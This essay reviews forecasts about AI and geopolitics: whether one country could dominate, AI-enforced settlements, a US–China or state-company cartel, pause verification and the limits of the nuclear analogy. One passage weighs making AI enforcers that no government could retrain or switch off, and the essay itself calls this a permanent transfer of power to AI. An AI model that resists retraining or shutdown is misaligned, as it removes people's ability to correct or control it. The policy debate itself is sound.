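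Davidson's main doubt about his own argument is that countries behind the leader can copy it. For example, American AI companies would compete to advise German factories, which would then build the new robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid its companies from making very profitable sales. Davidson concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop copying. He thinks an American-led bloc that extended today's chip controls would be the most likely to try.

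A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replied that leaks would fall sharply once AIs did the research, because no humans would know the secrets. That may be right about spying, but a rival could still buy a robot and take it apart.

### Settlement: rivals agree because neither can be sure of winning

*Freeing Thucydides* also argues that a second route is underrated. If nobody can be sure of winning, every country might do better to give up its weapons in exchange for a guaranteed share of the future. Until now nobody could have enforced such a deal, and the essay proposes using AI to enforce it. Rivals would hand their weapons to AI systems built to follow fixed rules indefinitely. To make sure the systems follow those rules, the rivals might train one jointly or inspect each other's models.

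The rivals could make a deal even if their goals were incompatible. If one side had a 70 percent chance of winning a war, both should prefer a lottery that gives that side the same odds of getting its way, because neither would have to fight. But AIs would have to be able to work out and verify such a deal, and leaders would have to trust the AIs. The essay predicts that this trust will grow as governments come to depend on AI to run their armed forces and economies.

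This deal resembles Hobbes's sovereignty by institution, with a machine as the sovereign. The founders would consent once, and nobody could leave afterwards. The essay admits that the deal would serve whoever held power when the founders made it. If the AIs were loyal to political leaders rather than to their countries, the leaders could take everything from everyone else.

A reader objected that as the stakes rise, the fear of losing may become intolerable and the rivalry may end "in fire". The essay concedes that faster change makes promises between rivals harder to trust, but expresses hope that higher stakes will also push them to negotiate. It gives no strong reason to expect the second effect to outweigh the first. Timing also looks like a problem, because the same research would produce both the trusted enforcer and the decisive weapon, and the enforcer would have to be ready first.

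### A cartel of leading powers

Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China make a more conventional agreement and then press other countries to comply, as the superpowers did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, co-written by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (Axios, *First look*, 2026), describes a scenario called Plan A that also starts with these two countries. It presents Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the two governments agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and resume in 2040.

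Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that two countries are enough, because other states and private companies also have significant AI capabilities. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. They think limits on AI itself are hopeless, since inspectors who learned enough to tell military from civilian AI would also learn military and commercial secrets. Their chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania commissioned with RAND.

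The cartel would instead keep military AI recognisable. Members would put digital watermarks in it, run it on separate hardware and make its decisions easier to audit. They would supply it to other countries only on the same terms. Vaynman and Volpe point out that long-range missiles and space rockets were deployed in similar ways until the superpowers moved their missiles into hardened silos and kept the rockets above ground, so observers could tell them apart.

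Companies might join for commercial reasons. Some buyers pay more for certified goods, such as wood from certified forests. Companies also fear being shut out of large markets. Governments can provide enforcement that companies could not afford, as customs agencies do for the Kimberley Process on diamonds.

This cartel would not limit how capable anyone's AI became, and a cheater could leave out the watermark and pass off a weapon as a civilian product. Audits would help only at sites the auditors knew about. Vaynman and Volpe accept that cheating would become too tempting if a country could hide a long lead or use AGI to eliminate its rivals.

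A pause is more ambitious and gives members more reason to cheat. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project in its scenario would have less than a 10 percent chance of succeeding. A reader of the group's blog replied that China could gain even from a failed project, because the agreement would have slowed the United States.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates how long two countries would find an AI pause worth keeping. Companies would go on installing chips during the pause, so the longer it lasted, the faster a secret project could catch up and the less time the other country would have to respond. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind a halted leader would need 12 months to catch up if it began at the start of the pause, but less than six months if it began two years later. More thorough monitoring can make up for this until the burden of monitoring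 exceeds the benefit of the pause.

| Terms of the pause | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| **Basic example** | 18.9 months |
| **Both countries also do verified safety research** | 25.5 months |
| **Monitoring costs half as much** | 31.8 months |
| **Monitoring costs twice as much** | It cannot begin |

Plan A's pause would have to last 60 months. The figures come from assumed values, so the exact number of months is unreliable, but the mechanism is plausible. The obvious remedy is to stop adding chips too, which would be a much larger sacrifice.

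### Drift: no effective rules in time

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson sees two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. He argues that only money and physical limits restrain them, and finds little sign of an arms control agreement.

*The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025) expects states to treat AGI as they have treated earlier information technologies, with few binding rules. States have made binding treaties on aircraft, chemical weapons and nuclear materials, but they have produced mostly recommendations on cyberattacks and nothing on the automation of warfare. The harm from information technologies is harder to see, so leaders feel less urgency about giving up an advantage.

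The 1906 radio convention is an exception, but it did not require states to give up weapons, so it gives little reason to hope for restraint.

A shock can change what governments will consider. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several stress that the atomic bomb briefly made radical plans respectable, though those plans still failed.

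### The size and duration of a lead

In late 2026 the best Chinese models appear to be six or seven months behind the best American ones. President Trump claimed a lead of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" in September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Whether such a lead lasts depends on its effects. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) simulated competition between a leader and a follower under thousands of different assumptions. Where capital could move quickly, a three-month head start led to a hundredfold income gap within twenty years in 46 percent of runs, and a 24-month head start did so in 62 percent. In both cases, the gap tended to close in about a fifth of runs.

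In 96 percent of the hundredfold cases, better AI directly sped up further progress in AI. Once the leader in those cases was five times richer, even a strong effort to hold back the leader's technology and hardware prevented the hundredfold gap only 12 percent of the time. These percentages are shares of the assumptions Sytsma tried, not probabilities. Across more than 60 percent of the range for the most important assumption, a technological gap widens by itself, so the model was always likely to produce many runaway leads.

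*Will there be an AI hegemon?* also emphasises speed. Napoleon's France and Nazi Germany expanded faster than their enemies could unite, then failed once their expansion slowed. On this argument, a very fast transition to superintelligence would favour the United States, while one that took decades would give other countries time to form coalitions.

A lead in AI of six months, or even a year, is too short for the United States to dictate terms to China today. But it is long enough to discourage a deal, since Trump gave it as his reason for not opening American AI to China. For now, this makes drift more likely, with rules neither agreed nor imposed. American dominance becomes much more likely if AI begins to accelerate its own development before China catches up.

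### The visibility of AI development

Large data centres are hard to hide, but outsiders cannot see what a company is training inside them or how good its unreleased models are. Because some chips are smuggled, even the amount of hardware is uncertain.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI in which states guess at each other's progress, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, another contributor, replies that racing makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being open, but competitors have strong reasons to keep their best methods secret.

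Poor visibility mainly favours drift, because a government will not stop if it cannot tell whether its rival has stopped. It also makes settlement harder, because rivals must know what they are bargaining over. Cheap, reliable chip monitoring would help a cartel most. In Gan's example, the cost of monitoring determines whether a pause can start.

### Chokepoints and the middle powers

The United States still has the most influence over advanced chips, but it needs its allies' factories. China controls much of the supply of rare earths and is trying to make its own chipmaking machines. These chokepoints would therefore give an American-Chinese cartel great power over everyone else, but they give the United States a weaker and probably temporary power over China.

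The United States and China are currently using AI rules against each other. The day after Trump and Xi met in November, the American treasury secretary said the United States would keep restricting advanced chips, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

Middle powers could try to stop the United States or China from imposing terms on them. An essay in Forethought's newsletter advises democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to help the United States in return for guaranteed access to its best AI. They could build data centres for American companies, buy shares in those companies, and make sure the United States would lose a lot by cutting them off. The essay argues that if the United States refused, they should be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead.

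The essay calls that threat far outside what politicians now consider. It would also be hard to carry out, because ASML's machines contain American parts and most of these countries rely on American protection. These countries would have the most influence before the United States had superintelligence, when it still needed their factories. The essay therefore suggests devices that would let allies disable American data centres if the United States broke its promises.

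As a further safeguard, middle powers could demand that American superintelligence refuse to attack them. This would bind the United States only if no future government could retrain the system or switch it off. The essay admits that this would permanently transfer power to AI, which voters might find insane.

Some have suggested that middle powers build their own open model. An 80,000 Hours interview with Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, raises the problem that American companies would then have only a few months to sell each new model before a free one undercut it. The US government would be unlikely to welcome that.

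### Shared fear of losing control

Both leaders have spoken of keeping humans in control of AI, but neither has offered to slow down. In September Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and CBS News reports that he accused China of wanting to stop American progress.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that states accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. It assumes that countries willing to negotiate over AI would view its risks similarly, partly because leading AI figures from the United States and China signed a statement on the danger in 2023. But scientists and executives do not decide whether to sign treaties, and the dispute is about whether governments will become willing to negotiate.

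According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw that they would both gain from limiting the bomb's spread. No such understanding exists about AI, which again favours drift. But this is probably the condition that could change fastest. A serious accident that frightened both governments would favour a cartel, because neither could feel safe while a third country continued developing AI.

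### The cost of coercing a nuclear-armed rival

China can retaliate with nuclear weapons however large the American lead in AI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to change this. An attacker would have to destroy nearly all of the defender's nuclear weapons at once with a plan it could never fully test, while the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from outside networks. Even a country made enormously richer by AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one.

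This is a strong objection to dominance by force, but it matters less if the leader simply outgrows everyone else. China might then remain independent and safe from invasion but have little say over rules elsewhere.

Karl Mueller, in the same collection, is more worried about what leaders believe. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons may still attack. It might also choose sabotage or a cyberattack that is too small or too hard to trace to provoke nuclear retaliation. Mueller suggests protecting AI facilities, threatening to respond, and reassuring the rival, but these measures can conflict. For example, a country that hardens its data centres cannot also leave them exposed to show that it means no harm.

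*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could credibly promise not to trample its adversaries if it gained a decisive advantage. It concludes that this would be very hard if the adversaries were sure the United States would gain that advantage and use it. Promises could help more while adversaries are still uncertain, by keeping their fear below the level at which they would attack.

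Nuclear weapons therefore make a settlement or drift more likely between the United States and China, which is consistent with the pattern that parity tends to produce consent. They do not protect countries that lack them, so the two powers could still form a cartel and impose its rules on others.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The cartel forecast draws heavily on nuclear history. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that this is a mistake. AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, so limiting AI means giving up much more. Even an old atomic bomb transforms a country's position, but the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They accept that superintelligence might change this but consider the idea unproven.

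Their most important objection is that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers move them, competitors will learn to make them, and better methods reduce the number a developer needs. A trained model is software that people can copy indefinitely and companies want to sell widely.

The ease of copying AI models weakens the comparison with nuclear technology much more after training than before it. Training a leading model still takes many chips running for a long time, and inspectors could look for them much as they look for enrichment plants. Once a model has been released or stolen, others can run it on far less hardware. Inspectors can weigh a country's uranium and ship it abroad, but they could never be sure they had deleted every copy of a model. A cartel might therefore be able to slow the development of the next generation of AI, even though it could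 not recall models that had already spread.

Private ownership is another difference between AI and nuclear weapons, though it is a smaller obstacle to agreement than it looks. In 1946 the American government owned the bombs it was negotiating over. Today it would have to bind companies with investors and foreign customers, and China would have to bind its own companies. But when the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026, the company complied and then bargained. Governments can evidently impose rules on these companies at home, but reaching agreement with each other is still harder.

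Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Telecommunication Union. These bodies are good models for testing standards and for rules that most countries gain by following, but they are much less helpful in dealing with a country that expects to gain by racing ahead.

Hatz points out that nuclear history can be useful even where the technologies differ. It seems most useful for understanding how governments bargain. Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and an American proposal to freeze AI development could look the same to China.
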